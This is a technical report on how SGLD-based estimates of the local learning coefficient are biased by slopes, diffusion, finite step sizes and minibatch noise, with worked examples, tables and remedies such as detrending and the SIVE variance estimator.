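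The sampler was fine-tuning the model. At the final checkpoint, the loss on closing brackets fell from 1.38 before sampling to 0.81 at the end of the whole-model chain, with nβ = 636. Pythia had learned to predict general text, so its weights were not at a minimum of the bracket loss. The loss also counted only positions where the next token was a closing bracket. An opening bracket would have been legal at 89% of these positions, so simply predicting fewer opening brackets would have lowered the loss.

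Hardly any of the chains' movement was downhill. At nβ = 1,700 and the smaller step size, the median ratio of the gradient move to the injected noise was 0.0014 per step. Even if every gradient had pointed the same way, descent would have made up only about 2% of the distance travelled (own calculation). But gradient moves add up and all lower the loss, while random moves largely cancel.

For small steps, the expected change in loss at the first step is

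(ε/2) × (sum of all curvatures − nβ|g|²),

so the loss falls at first if nβ|g|² exceeds the sum of the curvatures (own calculation). This agrees with *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, which warns that a sampler trains the model when the pull is weak, nβ is high and the step size is small. A larger step adds a loss from overshooting, which can mask the descent.

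### Free diffusion

Until the loss or the pull has much effect, each weight moves a typical distance of √(ε × steps). The loss trace stays flat if the loss is exactly flat in the directions the weights move, and rises if it is curved.

Ji and colleagues also ran chains with nβ = 1.77, where the gradient was about 100,000 times weaker than the noise. The weights moved by several times their typical size. At the final checkpoint, the whole-model chain had an average loss of 10.56, close to the 10.83 that a uniform guess over the model's vocabulary would give (own calculation). A control chain with the same noise and no loss gradient averaged 11.59. In a larger set of single-component runs at the same nβ, the loss was still rising over the recorded draws in 90.5% of runs. An LLC estimate from such a chain mostly measures how much random weight changes of a given size raise the loss.

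A chain that has stopped diffusing does not return to w*. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analyse a random walk in a quadratic bowl with many dimensions. Once its distance from the minimum levels off, the walk stays near the surface of a sphere. With a million directions of precision 101, like the flat one in the example, the sphere has a radius of about 100 and the distance fluctuates by less than 0.1% (own calculation). A constant distance from w* is therefore normal around a minimum and does not mean that the chain has found another minimum.

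### Movement towards wider parts of a valley

Random motion can also have a preferred direction when the valley floor is exactly level. Suppose a random walker moves on two rings of N points each that share one point. The shared point has four neighbours and every other point has two, so the walker visits it twice as often as any other. This is still only 1/N of the time, which falls to zero as the points become denser (own calculation), so a crossing of infinitely thin lines would not attract the walker in the limit. For a real chain, the volume around the lines causes the attraction.

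The loss u²v² produces the same inward push that makes SGD zigzag towards a degenerate point. At distance v along an arm of the cross and u across it, the gradient has a component 2u²v towards the centre. Since the average of u² is about 1/(2nβv²), the chain moves inwards by an average of

ε/(2v) per step.

The drift is equally strong at any nβ, because a higher nβ strengthens the gradient but narrows the spread across the arm by the same factor. With ε = 0.0001 and no pull, half of the chains that start at v = 1 reach the centre within about 7,000 steps, compared with 22,000 for an undirected random walk. The average of v² still stays constant at first, because a few chains move far outwards while most move inwards (own calculation).

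The same drift occurs in any valley whose curvature h changes along its length, not only at crossings. The chain moves towards lower curvature at an average rate of ε/4 times the relative change in h per unit distance. If a valley has many curved directions across it, their effects add up (own calculation). This drift is evidence that the valley widens, but the wider part need not be more degenerate.

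Toy simulations do not always match the theory. Simulated Brownian motion on two crossed valleys of constant width spent more time at the crossing than the density formula predicts. Exact Langevin dynamics would reproduce that formula, so the excess probably came from the simulation's finite steps. In a related simulation, noisy gradient descent avoided the crossing until the noise was stronger or a small regularization term was added. In one experiment in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, ordinary SGD stopped near a line of minima, while the posterior concentrated around the more degenerate origin as the amount of data grew.

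### Telling the causes apart

The table lists the differences for small steps with a weak pull (own calculation). The third column assumes that ε stays the same and the chain remains stable.

| Cause of drift | Loss trace | Effect of doubling nβ | Independent chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at w* | falls, eventually below its starting value | speed doubles | all move the same way |
| Free diffusion | level, or rising in curved directions | none | move in unrelated directions |
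| Widening valley | nearly level | almost none | most move towards the wider part |

The cosine of the angle between two chains' displacements from w* is a sensitive test for a common direction. If 2% of each displacement is a shared drift, the cosine is about 0.0004, whereas pure diffusion in a billion dimensions would typically give 0.00003 (own calculation). The chains need independent noise and independent batches, since shared randomness would also align them.

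Another test is to run a control chain like that of Ji and colleagues, with the same noise but no loss gradient, and subtract its path from that of the ordinary chain. This removes most of the diffusion and leaves the effect of the loss. To distinguish a slope from a widening valley, one can measure the gradient at w* directly. The squared length of a minibatch gradient overestimates that of the full gradient on average because it includes the noise, but the inner product of gradients from two independent batches is correct on average (own calculation).

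### Remedies for a slope

Training longer reduces the slope itself, but it takes compute and changes the network, so it doesn't help someone who wants to study a particular checkpoint from the middle of training. It also doesn't remove the slope if training and sampling use different losses. In one set of experiments, Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with a penalty α|w|² on large weights and then sampled the loss without it. At a minimum of the penalized loss, the gradient of the original loss is −2αw. If |w| = 10 and α = 0.0001, this slope could lower the estimate by up to 4 at nβ = 1000 and γ = 1 (own calculation). Including the penalty in the sampled loss would avoid the problem, but the estimate would then describe the penalized loss.

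Increasing γ reduces the slope's contribution, but it also reduces the contribution of flat directions. The table shows the result for a perfect sampler in the three-direction example, with nβ = 1000 and a slope of 0.01 in the degenerate direction (own calculation). Without the slope, the true value would be 1.

| γ | Contribution of curvature | Contribution of slope | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
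| 1 | 0.995 | −100 | −99.0 |
| 10 | 0.954 | −10 | −9.0 |
| 100 | 0.745 | −1 | −0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.255 | −0.01 | 0.25 |

No value of γ gives a correct estimate, and a positive estimate only means that γ was large enough to hide the slope. On Pythia-1B, keeping the weights within 5% of their typical size required γ of about 700,000. According to Ji and colleagues, the loss gradient was negligible at that value, and the chain's samples reflected only the pull toward the starting point.

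Lowering nβ and γ together works better in this example. At nβ = 10 and γ = 0.01, curvature still contributes 0.995, while the slope contributes −1 instead of −100. But the chain also spreads ten times as far in the degenerate direction, and a real network may look quite different at that distance (own calculation).

Discarding chains makes sense when only some reach lower loss. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studied small networks that store more features than they have dimensions, and found negative estimates when a chain dropped into a different phase. For known critical points, the researchers ran ten chains and rejected any with more than 5% of its samples below the starting loss. They chose the step size so that most chains passed. Rejecting chains suits sudden escapes, which happen at different times in different chains. On a steady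 slope, every chain will eventually fail, and keeping the few that pass would hide the problem.

### Sampling at right angles to the gradient

The hackathon project *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (2023) tried a more targeted remedy. It trained small networks to add numbers modulo a prime, and tested how estimates of the learning coefficient scale with the prime in fully trained networks. It also tracked the estimate during training, where at each checkpoint it let the sampler move only at right angles to the gradient at its starting point.

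This makes the gradient of the restricted loss exactly zero at w* and removes only one of the sampler's thousands of directions. For a regular minimum, losing that direction would lower the estimate by at most ½. But w* may still be a saddle of the restricted loss, in which case the chain can move to lower loss along another direction.

The estimates closely followed the validation loss, even though the sampler used only training data, and they changed when the network moved from memorizing examples to generalizing. They also looked similar across runs. According to the project, however, they are much more sensitive to the sampler's settings than estimates at minima, and there is no exact theoretical value to compare them with.

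Near any point with a nonzero gradient, a smooth change of coordinates can make the loss exactly linear. For example, if z = x + ay², the loss x + ay² is z in the coordinates (z, y). At the origin, the restricted sampler measures curvature 2a in (x, y) but in (z, y) it measures none (own calculation). Its result therefore depends on how the network represents its function, whereas λ at a minimum does not. The sampler's result can be useful for comparing checkpoints of one architecture, but it is not a learning coefficient.

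Ji and colleagues avoided the slope by using a different loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the original and the perturbed model, which is zero at w* and never negative. They also restricted the analysis to a region where the predictions barely changed. Their estimates describe the model's sensitivity to changes in its weights, rather than its performance on the task. On the bracket task, the estimates ranked the model's components almost exactly as the sum of the curvatures did, with a rank correlation of 0.997, so at those settings the sampler added little to that simpler calculation.

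### Smooth curves from pure noise

Plots of a chain's path can make free diffusion look like directed movement. Researchers often draw such plots from the first few principal components, which are smooth waves in time even for a pure random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derived the exact form for a walk with many more dimensions than steps. The position along component k follows a cosine with k half-periods over the whole run, and the component accounts for a fraction

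6/(π²k²)

of the total variance. That is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second.

Half a period of a cosine moves steadily from one extreme to the other, so the first component looks like a consistent trend that explains most of the movement. The first two components trace a parabola when plotted against each other, and other pairs trace similarly smooth loops called Lissajous curves. A simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predictions. The shapes do not depend on the details of the noise, and they persist under a quadratic loss if enough directions are still spreading at the end of the run.

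Real drift raises the first component's share of the variance above 61%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found this excess in the training path of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, especially near the end of training. The remaining components resembled those of a random walk. But the test is insensitive to weak drift. A drift that makes up 2% of the distance travelled, as estimated for Pythia, would add only about 0.02% to the variance (own calculation), yet that drift was enough to make the LLC estimates strongly negative.

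### Does the speed of diffusion reveal the LLC?

In the porous-medium model of Hennick and De Baerdemacker, the low-loss weights act as the pores through which SGD spreads late in training. The distance travelled grows as a power of time, with the exponent

d_s/(2λ),

where d_s, the spectral dimension, describes how quickly the process explores new volume. The paper also argues that d_s is at most λ, so late diffusion should be no faster than an ordinary random walk, whose exponent is ½.

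The theory assumes large batches, a small learning rate, weights near a critical point and diffusion that one number can describe for all directions. It also treats λ as a fractal dimension of the pores. This is questionable, because the dimension of a porous medium describes how volume grows with distance, while λ describes how volume shrinks as the permitted loss decreases. A direction in which the loss is constant adds 1 to the fractal dimension but 0 to λ (own calculation).

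Power laws fit the displacement curves well. The exponents were 0.33, 0.32 and 0.49 for three small language models and between 0.001 and 0.004 for three image classifiers. With an exponent of 0.004, the distance grows by only 3% when the time increases a thousandfold (own calculation), so the image classifiers had practically stopped moving.

These fits do not test the role of λ. Hennick and De Baerdemacker measured the exponent, estimated λ with a sampler and then calculated d_s as 2λ times the exponent, so any value of λ would have fitted equally well. Checking that d_s is at most λ does not test the role of λ either, because it reduces to checking that the exponent is at most ½ (own calculation).

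Two other results are more informative. Across many small networks trained on handwritten digits, the average LLC estimate correlated strongly with the total distance the weights travelled, regardless of the diffusion model. In a second experiment, the researchers compared the solutions SGD reached on a simple two-class problem with samples from SGLD. SGD favoured solutions with lower LLC estimates, and the two distributions almost agreed after a correction based on the theory. But the researchers chose a length scale in the correction by comparing the theory with the observed SGD distribution, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. Calculating λ from the speed of diffusion would require an independent measurement of d_s, which the paper does not provide.

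## Removing slow trends and minibatch noise from the traces

The loss trace of a real network usually mixes slow drift with fast fluctuation. Descent and flat directions change the loss over hundreds or thousands of steps, while sharp directions change it from one step to the next. If the loss is recorded on minibatches, the choice of batch adds more fast fluctuation, unrelated to the weights. A high-pass filter removes the drift but keeps this minibatch noise, which needs a separate correction.

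### Using the variance instead of the mean

High-pass filtering rules out the usual LLC estimate, because that estimate depends on the average loss along the chain and the filter brings this average to zero. Only variances and covariances can still be estimated from the filtered traces.

The variance also contains the exponent λ. Under the assumptions that gave a mean excess loss of λ/nβ, the excess loss follows a gamma distribution, whose variance is λ/(nβ)². Hence

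scaled variance = (nβ)² × variance of the loss along the chain

should also be close to λ. Toru Imai proposed this estimator in 2019 and, as Cai recounts, proved that it converges to the learning coefficient when β = c/log n for a constant c. It doesn't need the loss at w*, since adding a constant to the loss leaves the variance unchanged. This is useful in the middle of training, when nobody knows the lowest loss nearby. It does not remove the effect of a slope, which adds to the variance.

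The variance is harder to measure than the mean. With independent draws, its standard error is √(2λ + 6) times that of the usual LLC estimate. The variance therefore needs 8 times as many draws for equal precision when λ = 1, and about 200 times as many when λ = 100 (own calculation).

In the three-direction example, a perfect sampler would give a scaled variance of 0.99. At ε = 0.0001 the finite step raises this to 1.38, with 0.89 from the sharp direction, 0.49 from the flat one and nothing from the degenerate one. A filter that removed the flat direction completely would leave a trace with no information about that direction and a scaled variance of 0.89 (own calculation). This is closer to the true λ of 1 than the unfiltered value, but only because the finite-step error and the loss of the flat direction partly cancel.

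### When a trace needs a filter

A chain that has settled and has run for many times its longest relaxation time needs no filter, because its loss fluctuates about a fixed mean. If a trend remains after a reasonable burn-in, either the chain is still descending or some directions relax too slowly for a chain of that length. The tests in the previous section, such as doubling nβ and comparing independent chains, can help identify which. The fraction of the variance that a filter removes measures how much of the movement is slow.

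Trends distort variances much more than means. If the loss changes steadily by D over the recorded draws, the trend adds D²/12 to the variance. Suppose a network has an LLC of 1,000 and its excess loss drifts by 20% during the recording. The average moves by no more than 20%, but the scaled variance gains about 3,300, more than three times the LLC (own calculation).

### Burn-in, detrending and moving averages

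No published study appears to apply high-pass filters to SGLD traces from trained networks, or to compare these filters with burn-in and detrending. The three-direction example at least shows how the methods differ.

The table gives the expected scaled variance (own calculation) for chains of 5,000 steps that start at w*. In the last column, the loss also has a slope of 0.01 in the degenerate direction, so the chain descends throughout the run. The moving averages are centred on the current step, and the calculation ignores the ends of the chain.

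| Treatment of the loss trace | No slope | Slope of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 50 |
| Discard the first 2,500 steps | 1.34 | 14 |
| Subtract a fitted straight line | 1.33 | 4.7 |
| Subtract a moving average over 1,001 steps | 1.27 | 2.1 |
| Subtract a moving average over 501 steps | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| Subtract a moving average over 101 steps | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Subtract a moving average over 11 steps | 0.76 | 0.77 |
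| Subtract the average over all chains at each step | 1.37 | 23 |

Burn-in works well for a trend that ends, such as the initial rise of the loss as the chain spreads out. It does little for a descent that takes tens of thousands of steps, because the trace slopes almost as steeply in the second half of the run as in the first. Burn-in also leaves the remaining draws unaltered, so their average loss is still usable.

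Subtracting a fitted line removes nearly all of the steady descent. The value stays at 4.7 because the chain also wanders randomly along the slope, and subtracting a straight line cannot remove that motion. Detrending hardly affects the first two directions, which fluctuate many times during the run.

Subtracting a moving average also reduces the wandering, but it removes variance from the flat direction as well. With a window of 101 steps, the filter keeps 98% of the variance from the sharp direction and only about a sixth of that from the flat one. With 11 steps, it begins to remove the sharp direction too. No window recovers the value of 1.35 by removing only the drift. One between 101 and 501 steps would give that value, but only because the remaining drift would make up for the variance lost from the flat direction.

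The method in the last row relies on all chains starting at w* and so sharing the same expected drift. Subtracting their average at each step removes this drift while keeping slow random movement, and the variance formula then has to allow for the number of chains. The method needs several chains with independent noise. It gives 23 with the slope because the chains spread apart along the slope, where their losses differ. This spread is a real part of the distribution they are sampling, and with a longer run the value would keep rising, to about 101 (own calculation).

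### Reporting several cutoffs

Because every window discards some directions, a single filtered value is hard to interpret. A window of M steps removes about half the variance contributed by a direction of curvature

4/(εnβM),

and more from flatter directions. In the three-direction example, a window of 400 steps corresponds to a curvature of 0.1. At the settings Carroll and colleagues used for their regression transformers, a window of 500 steps would correspond to a curvature of about 5 (own calculation). A filter that looks gentle on a plot can therefore remove most of the directions in a network.

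Reporting the unfiltered value together with values for several windows, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, is more informative because the differences show where the variance comes from. In the example without a slope, widening the window from 101 to 1,001 steps raises the scaled variance from 0.96 to 1.27, and almost all of the increase comes from the flat direction. Each well-sampled quadratic direction contributes about ½, so such an increase gives a rough count of the directions in a range of curvatures, provided that the finite step and any descent have little effect (own calculation). A value that keeps rising up to the longest possible window indicates movement slower than the chain can resolve.

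Researchers should give window lengths in sampler steps, because they often record only every tenth or thirtieth step. They should also report ε and nβ, because converting a window length to a curvature requires both.

### Why drift makes unrelated examples correlate

Some methods record a separate loss trace for each example and look for examples whose losses move together. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses such traces to estimate how giving one training example more weight would change the loss on another. For a small change, the effect per unit of added weight is minus the covariance of the two losses over the local posterior. The covariance should be high when the same changes to the model's parameters raise both losses.

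If the chain drifts, two losses can rise together only because both depend on time. If they change steadily by totals of D₁ and D₂ during the recording, the drift adds D₁D₂/12 to their covariance. When their fluctuations are unrelated and each change is four times the standard deviation of that loss's fluctuations, the correlation will be about 0.57. If each change is ten times the standard deviation, it will be about 0.89. If the losses drift in opposite directions, the spurious correlation is negative (own calculation).

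The standard algorithm does not remove this effect. Kreer and colleagues subtract one mean per example, pooled over all chains and steps, so any trend within the chains remains in the covariance. They often use correlations instead of covariances so that examples with highly variable losses don't dominate, but this does not remove trends either.

The main protection is to let the chain settle before using its draws. Kreer and colleagues discarded no burn-in steps in four of the seven settings they list. One of these used ε = 5 × 10⁻⁶, γ = 300 and 500 draws per chain. In that setting, with the plain update rule, the pull alone would take about 1,300 steps to settle the chain along a flat direction (own calculation). A preconditioned sampler, which they recommend, could settle sooner.

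Retraining experiments by Kreer and colleagues suggest that the problem can be manageable. They retrained a small image classifier on 100 random subsets of its data and compared the resulting losses with the sampler's predictions. With 100 burn-in steps, the predictions were about equally accurate across values of nβ and γ as long as the loss trace converged. Overall, the method performed about as well as EK-FAC, an established method based on an approximate Hessian. But on a language model with 14 million weights, it scored 0.11 even after a wide search over settings, compared with 0.22 for EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to sampling difficulties but did not test whether drift caused it.

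*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) also depends on such correlations. It detects unusual behaviour in a model by comparing the loss traces of new inputs with those of trusted ones. It uses a single chain with optional burn-in. One chain is enough to calculate correlations, but not to subtract the drift that several chains would share.

### When slow movement is the signal

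A filter can also remove real covariance. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* considers a posterior divided between two regions, with probabilities π and 1 − π. The covariance of two losses is then the average covariance within the regions plus

π(1 − π) × (difference in mean loss 1) × (difference in mean loss 2),

where each difference is between the two regions. The second term is largest when the regions are equally likely, so the paper predicts that influence can peak when a network changes from one kind of solution to another.

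The same formula applies to the early and late halves of a drifting chain, with π = ½. There the second term is an artefact, because the division into halves depends on when the run started and ended. If the chain instead moves back and forth between two regions many times, the term is real, and a filter with a short window would remove most of it. A single jump is not enough to distinguish the two cases, because it gives little information about how much time the chain would eventually spend in each region.

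Removing drift leaves other spurious correlations in place. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) reports that images with the same label often have correlated losses because of noise in the unembedding weights, which turn the network's internal state into a score for each label. Noise that raises the score for "cat" lowers the loss on every picture of a cat. The effect is so strong that ten steps of SGLD on an untrained network were enough to recover the labels perfectly. A high-pass filter would not remove this noise because it enters at every step, but holding the unembedding weights fixed would. For language models, *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* excludes pairs of identical tokens from its group averages of influence to avoid spuriously high values.

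For each of 144 components of Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues compared the strength of its response to sampling with the result of a separate probe related to the distance from the opening bracket. Across 148 training checkpoints, the median correlation was 0.46, even after they controlled for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. When they correlated the changes between neighbouring checkpoints instead, the median fell to 0.02. Taking differences is a simple high-pass filter, so most of the original association probably came from a slow trend common to both measures. But differencing also amplifies measurement noise, which could hide a weak relationship between the changes.

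### Minibatch noise in the recorded loss

Kreer and colleagues calculate each example's loss separately from the minibatch that drives the sampler, so the choice of batch adds no noise to the recorded losses. Many loss traces instead record the loss of a random minibatch at each step. Over a long run, this noise averages out of the usual LLC estimate, but it still increases the variance of the recorded losses. At nβ = 1000, batch losses with a standard deviation of 0.01 would add 100 to the three-direction example's scaled variance of 1.38 (own calculation).

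No filter over time can separate the minibatch noise from the signal. Subtracting a moving average over M steps reduces the noise variance by only a fraction 1/M. Smoothing the trace would reduce it much more, but would also remove the motion along sharp directions, which changes almost as quickly as the noise (own calculation).

Cai separates the two by evaluating the loss several times without moving the weights. Any difference between those evaluations must come from the batches. The resulting method, the Shift-Invariant Variance Estimator (SIVE), works as follows:

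1. At each recorded step, draw N fresh batches and calculate the loss of each at the current weights.
2. Record the mean of these N losses and their variance, s².
3. After the run, calculate the variance of the recorded means.
4. Subtract the average of s²/N, which is the part of that variance due to the batches.
5. Multiply the result by (nβ)².

With N = 2, this is essentially the covariance between two loss traces from the same chain, each computed on its own batches. Changes in the weights affect both traces, but the batch noise in one is independent of the batch noise in the other (own calculation).

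Cai proves that the estimate is correct on average for the path the chain took, whether or not the chain has settled. The proof requires that the evaluation batches not be used to update the weights, so the losses the sampler has already calculated for its gradients can't be used. The method corrects only the recorded loss, not drift, finite-step bias or the effect of noisy gradients on the path. To combine it with a moving average over M steps, one can filter the recorded means and subtract (1 − 1/M) times the average of s²/N (own calculation).

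### Two losses with known answers

Cai tested SIVE in the runs on w² and u²v² described earlier, with nβ = 10,000. Each recorded value was the mean of 64 losses, each with artificial noise of standard deviation 0.002. This noise should add 10,000² × 0.002²/64 = 6.25 to the scaled variance. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs.

| Estimate | w² | u²v² |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled variance without correction | 6.83 ± 0.03 | 6.68 ± 0.09 |
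| SIVE | 0.58 ± 0.04 | 0.43 ± 0.10 |
| Mean loss above the lowest recorded value | 11.02 ± 0.45 | 10.98 ± 0.31 |

The correction works well in both cases. For w² the expected value is 0.55, allowing for the finite step. For u²v² it is about 0.42, though that figure assumes very small steps. The third row shows a simple estimate of the LLC for when the loss at the minimum is unknown, using the lowest of 70,000 noisy loss values in its place. The estimate fails because that value is too low by about 0.001, and multiplying by nβ turns this into an error of about 10.

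With two repeated evaluations per step, SIVE gave 1.83 ± 1.20 for u²v². With eight or more, the averages were between 0.37 and 0.52. Part of the excess with two evaluations came from replacing negative estimates with zero, which biases the average upwards.

### Five digit classifiers

Cai then trained five small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, and sampled around their weights after every epoch. Each recorded value was the mean over 512 batches of 64 images. The table shows averages over the five networks, with five chains per network.

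| Epoch | Scaled variance without correction | Share due to batch noise | SIVE | Usual LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,084 | 55.1% | 1,385 | −3,161 |
| 40 | 801 | 77.5% | 180 | 253 |
| 100 | 559 | 59.2% | 228 | 373 |

The uncorrected variance fell from epoch 40 to epoch 100 in all five networks. After the correction, the variance reached a minimum between epochs 37 and 49 and then rose by 28% to 39%. This rise was not visible in the uncorrected variance because the batch noise fell by more than the rest of the variance grew.

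Noise accounts for most of the variance, even though each value averages over 32,768 images, because the values are multiplied by nβ = 10,000. The error in each value at epoch 40 was only about 0.0025, but multiplying it by 10,000 gives 25, and squaring that gives a variance of about 620. Evaluating all 60,000 training images at each step would have removed the batch noise completely and taken less than twice as much computation (own calculation). Repeated evaluation is therefore more useful for datasets that are too large to evaluate in full.

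### Does the late rise reflect curvature?

The result depends on the strength of the pull. Cai set the pull's width, 1/√γ, to a multiple of the typical size of the network's weights. The table shows the results at four widths. The late change is the value at epoch 100 minus the value at epoch 40.

| Width of the pull | SIVE at epoch 40 | Noise share at epoch 40 | Late change, uncorrected | Late change, SIVE | Networks with a rise in SIVE |
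|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65 | 88.2% | −346 | +5.5 | 5 of 5 |
| 1 | 180 | 77.5% | −242 | +48 | 5 of 5 |
| 2 | 463 | 67.2% | −8 | +101 | 5 of 5 |
| 4 | 840 | 62.5% | +76 | +53 | 4 of 5 |

The rise appeared in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and width, so it is unlikely to be due to a single setting. At the largest width, however, it varied greatly between networks, and the average uncorrected variance rose too. SIVE at epoch 40 grew thirteenfold from the smallest width to the largest, so none of these values is the network's learning coefficient. In the checkpoints Cai examined, the typical displacement of the weights differed from the width of the pull by at most about 1%. This suggests that the loss confined the chain in only a small fraction of directions (own calculation).

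Cai also tested whether the slope at each checkpoint could explain the rise, by calculating the full gradient g at w* and subtracting g·(w − w*) from each recorded loss. Cai calls this linear detrending, but it removes the part of the loss that is linear in the weights, not a trend over time. After the subtraction, the rise remained in only 3 of the 20 combinations across all four widths. At width 1, the average late change was −65, with a standard deviation of 119, and two of the five networks still showed a rise.

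The slope did not necessarily cause the rise. The total variance is the sum of the variance of the linear part, the variance of the remainder, and twice their covariance. At width 1, these terms changed by −167, −65 and +280 between epochs 40 and 100, which adds up to the original rise of 48.

A slope that shrinks during training could produce this pattern on a quadratic loss. Let p = nβh/k be the fraction of the posterior's precision that comes from the loss. If the slope contributes a to the variance of the linear part, it also contributes ap² to the remainder and −2ap to the covariance term, because the chain has moved downhill to where the slope is gentler. Its total contribution is only a(1 − p)². With p = 0.84, a shrinking slope would explain the changes of −167 in the linear part's variance and +280 in the covariance term, and would lower the remainder by 117. Since the remainder fell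 by only 65, curvature would have added about 52 (own calculation).

This explanation has as many unknowns as numbers to fit, so the fit is not evidence for it. At widths 2 and 4, the late changes after subtracting the linear part were −818 and −8,999, with standard deviations of similar size (876 and 8,404). The linear approximation at w* was therefore probably poor over such distances. Cai interprets SIVE as a measure of how much the loss fluctuates at a stated width, not a pure measure of curvature.

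## Telling sharpness from degeneracy

The learning coefficient λ does not depend on how steep a minimum is, but the step-size limit depends almost entirely on it. Measuring both with one sampler can therefore help separate a sharp minimum from a degenerate one. In practice the separation is imperfect, because the step size, the pull and the chain length all make the LLC estimate partly sensitive to sharpness.

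### What the LLC estimate counts

On a quadratic loss, a direction of curvature h has an average excess loss of ½h times the chain's variance. Multiplying by nβ and inserting the variance formula for finite steps gives that direction's contribution to the LLC estimate:

½ × nβh/(nβh + γ) × 1/(1 − εk/4), where k = nβh + γ.

The estimate is the sum of these contributions over all directions. The first fraction is near 1 where the loss outweighs the pull and near 0 in the opposite case. Bayesian statisticians call the sum of these fractions the effective dimension, so a perfect sampler returns half the effective dimension. The last factor is the inflation due to finite steps.

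The table applies the formula to the three-direction example and four variations on it, with nβ = 1000 and γ = 1 (own calculation).

| Curvatures | LLC estimate, perfect sampler | LLC estimate at ε = 0.0001 | Step-size limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0.1, 0 | 0.995 | 1.16 | 0.0004 |
| 1,000, 0.1, 0 | 0.995 | diverges | 0.000004 |
| 10, 0.001, 0 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.0004 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.0004 |
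| 10, 10, 10 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.0004 |

Making the sharpest direction 100 times sharper leaves the perfect estimate unchanged but divides the step-size limit by 100. Changing the other two directions moves the estimate between 0.50 and 1.50 without affecting the limit. In the third row, the second direction has curvature equal to the threshold γ/nβ, so it counts as half a direction.

The estimate from a real chain at a fixed step size does depend on curvature. If the sharpest curvature in the example doubled from 10 to 20, the estimate at ε = 0.0001 would rise from 1.16 to 1.50, although λ would still be 1 (own calculation). An estimate that rises during training may therefore reflect sharpening rather than a less degenerate minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that plain SGLD with too large a step can return plausible but inaccurate estimates without obvious signs of trouble.

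Repeating the run at half the step size is a simple check. In the three-direction example, this gives 1.07, and extrapolating linearly from the two values to ε = 0 gives 0.97, much closer to the exact 0.995 (own calculation).

### Changing the temperature

A temperature sweep repeats the estimate at several values of nβ. The next table shows the estimates a perfect sampler would return with γ = 1. The last row uses Cai's exact formula for u²v², and the other rows are this report's own calculations.

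| Loss | nβ = 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-direction example | 0.745 | 0.954 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 |
| w² | 0.476 | 0.498 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.225 | 0.242 | 0.247 | 0.249 | 0.250 | 1/4 |
| u²v² | 0.290 | 0.354 | 0.390 | 0.412 | 0.438 | 1/2 |

The first three losses plateau at λ, regardless of curvature. Curvature affects where the rise occurs, because a quadratic direction with curvature h reaches half its final contribution at nβ = γ/h, which is 0.1 for h = 10 and 10 for h = 0.1.

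The loss u²v² has no plateau in this range. For large nβ, Cai's formula is approximately

½ − 1/(log(16nβ/γ²) − 0.577).

Getting within 0.01 of ½ at γ = 1 would require nβ above 10⁴² (own calculation). The pull causes the entire shortfall, which equals γ/2 times the average of u². This average falls very slowly as nβ grows, because the chain can still travel far along the arms of the cross. In Cai's runs, with nβ = 10,000, γ = 0.25 and the pull centred slightly away from the crossing, the exact value was 0.430 and the chains gave 0.398 ± 0.042. No comparable formula exists for finite steps, because the equation for the average of u²v² involves the average of u²v⁴, whose own equation involves still higher powers.

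A plateau means that the loss keeps the same shape, apart from its scale, over the distances the chain explores, but the shape may differ at smaller distances. For example, the loss 0.005w² + w⁴ has λ = ½, but without a pull the estimate is only 0.26 at nβ = 100, where the quartic term dominates, and reaches 0.48 at nβ = 1,000,000 (own calculation). The height of a plateau also doesn't identify the directions that produce it, since one quadratic direction and two quartic ones both give ½.

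The step size has to shrink as nβ increases. With ε fixed at 0.0001, overshooting alone would raise the estimate in the three-direction example from 0.97 at nβ = 100 to 1.16 at 1,000 and 2.50 at 3,000. Holding ε × nβ constant keeps the inflation nearly constant, although the estimate may then plateau at the wrong value (own calculation).

A slow rise like that of u²v² could also come from quadratic directions whose curvatures span many orders of magnitude. Multiplying both nβ and γ by 10 and dividing ε by 10 can separate the two cases. On a quadratic loss, this shrinks every displacement by √10 and changes nothing else, so the estimate stays the same even if the chain is too short or the step too large. On u²v², starting from nβ = 1000 and γ = 1, a perfect sampler's estimate falls from 0.390 to 0.354. On w⁴, the estimate barely changes, but the relaxation time roughly triples. The test requires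 a negligible slope at w* and batches ten times larger to keep the minibatch noise in proportion (own calculation).

### A plateau without a quadratic loss

Jules, Brener and colleagues (2023), in *Charting the Topography of the Neural Network Landscape with Thermal-Like Noise*, ran such a sweep on a small classifier. Their ReLU network had 883 weights in three hidden layers and learned 300 random inputs with random labels from three classes. After training brought the loss almost to zero, they ran Langevin dynamics from the final weights with no pull and with full gradients, so the injected noise was the only randomness. They varied the temperature T, which is 1/nβ in the notation used here.

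The loss settled at a level proportional to T, with a standard deviation also proportional to T, and its values followed the gamma distribution that a quadratic loss would produce. Fitting this distribution gave 20 to 60 constrained directions, with slightly fewer at higher temperatures. The corresponding LLC estimates are 10 to 30, compared with about 440 for a regular minimum with 883 weights (own calculation).

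A few training examples appear to set this number. The network classified most examples so confidently that they added almost nothing to the loss. Jules and colleagues calculated the effective number of examples that did contribute, which was close to half the number of constrained directions.

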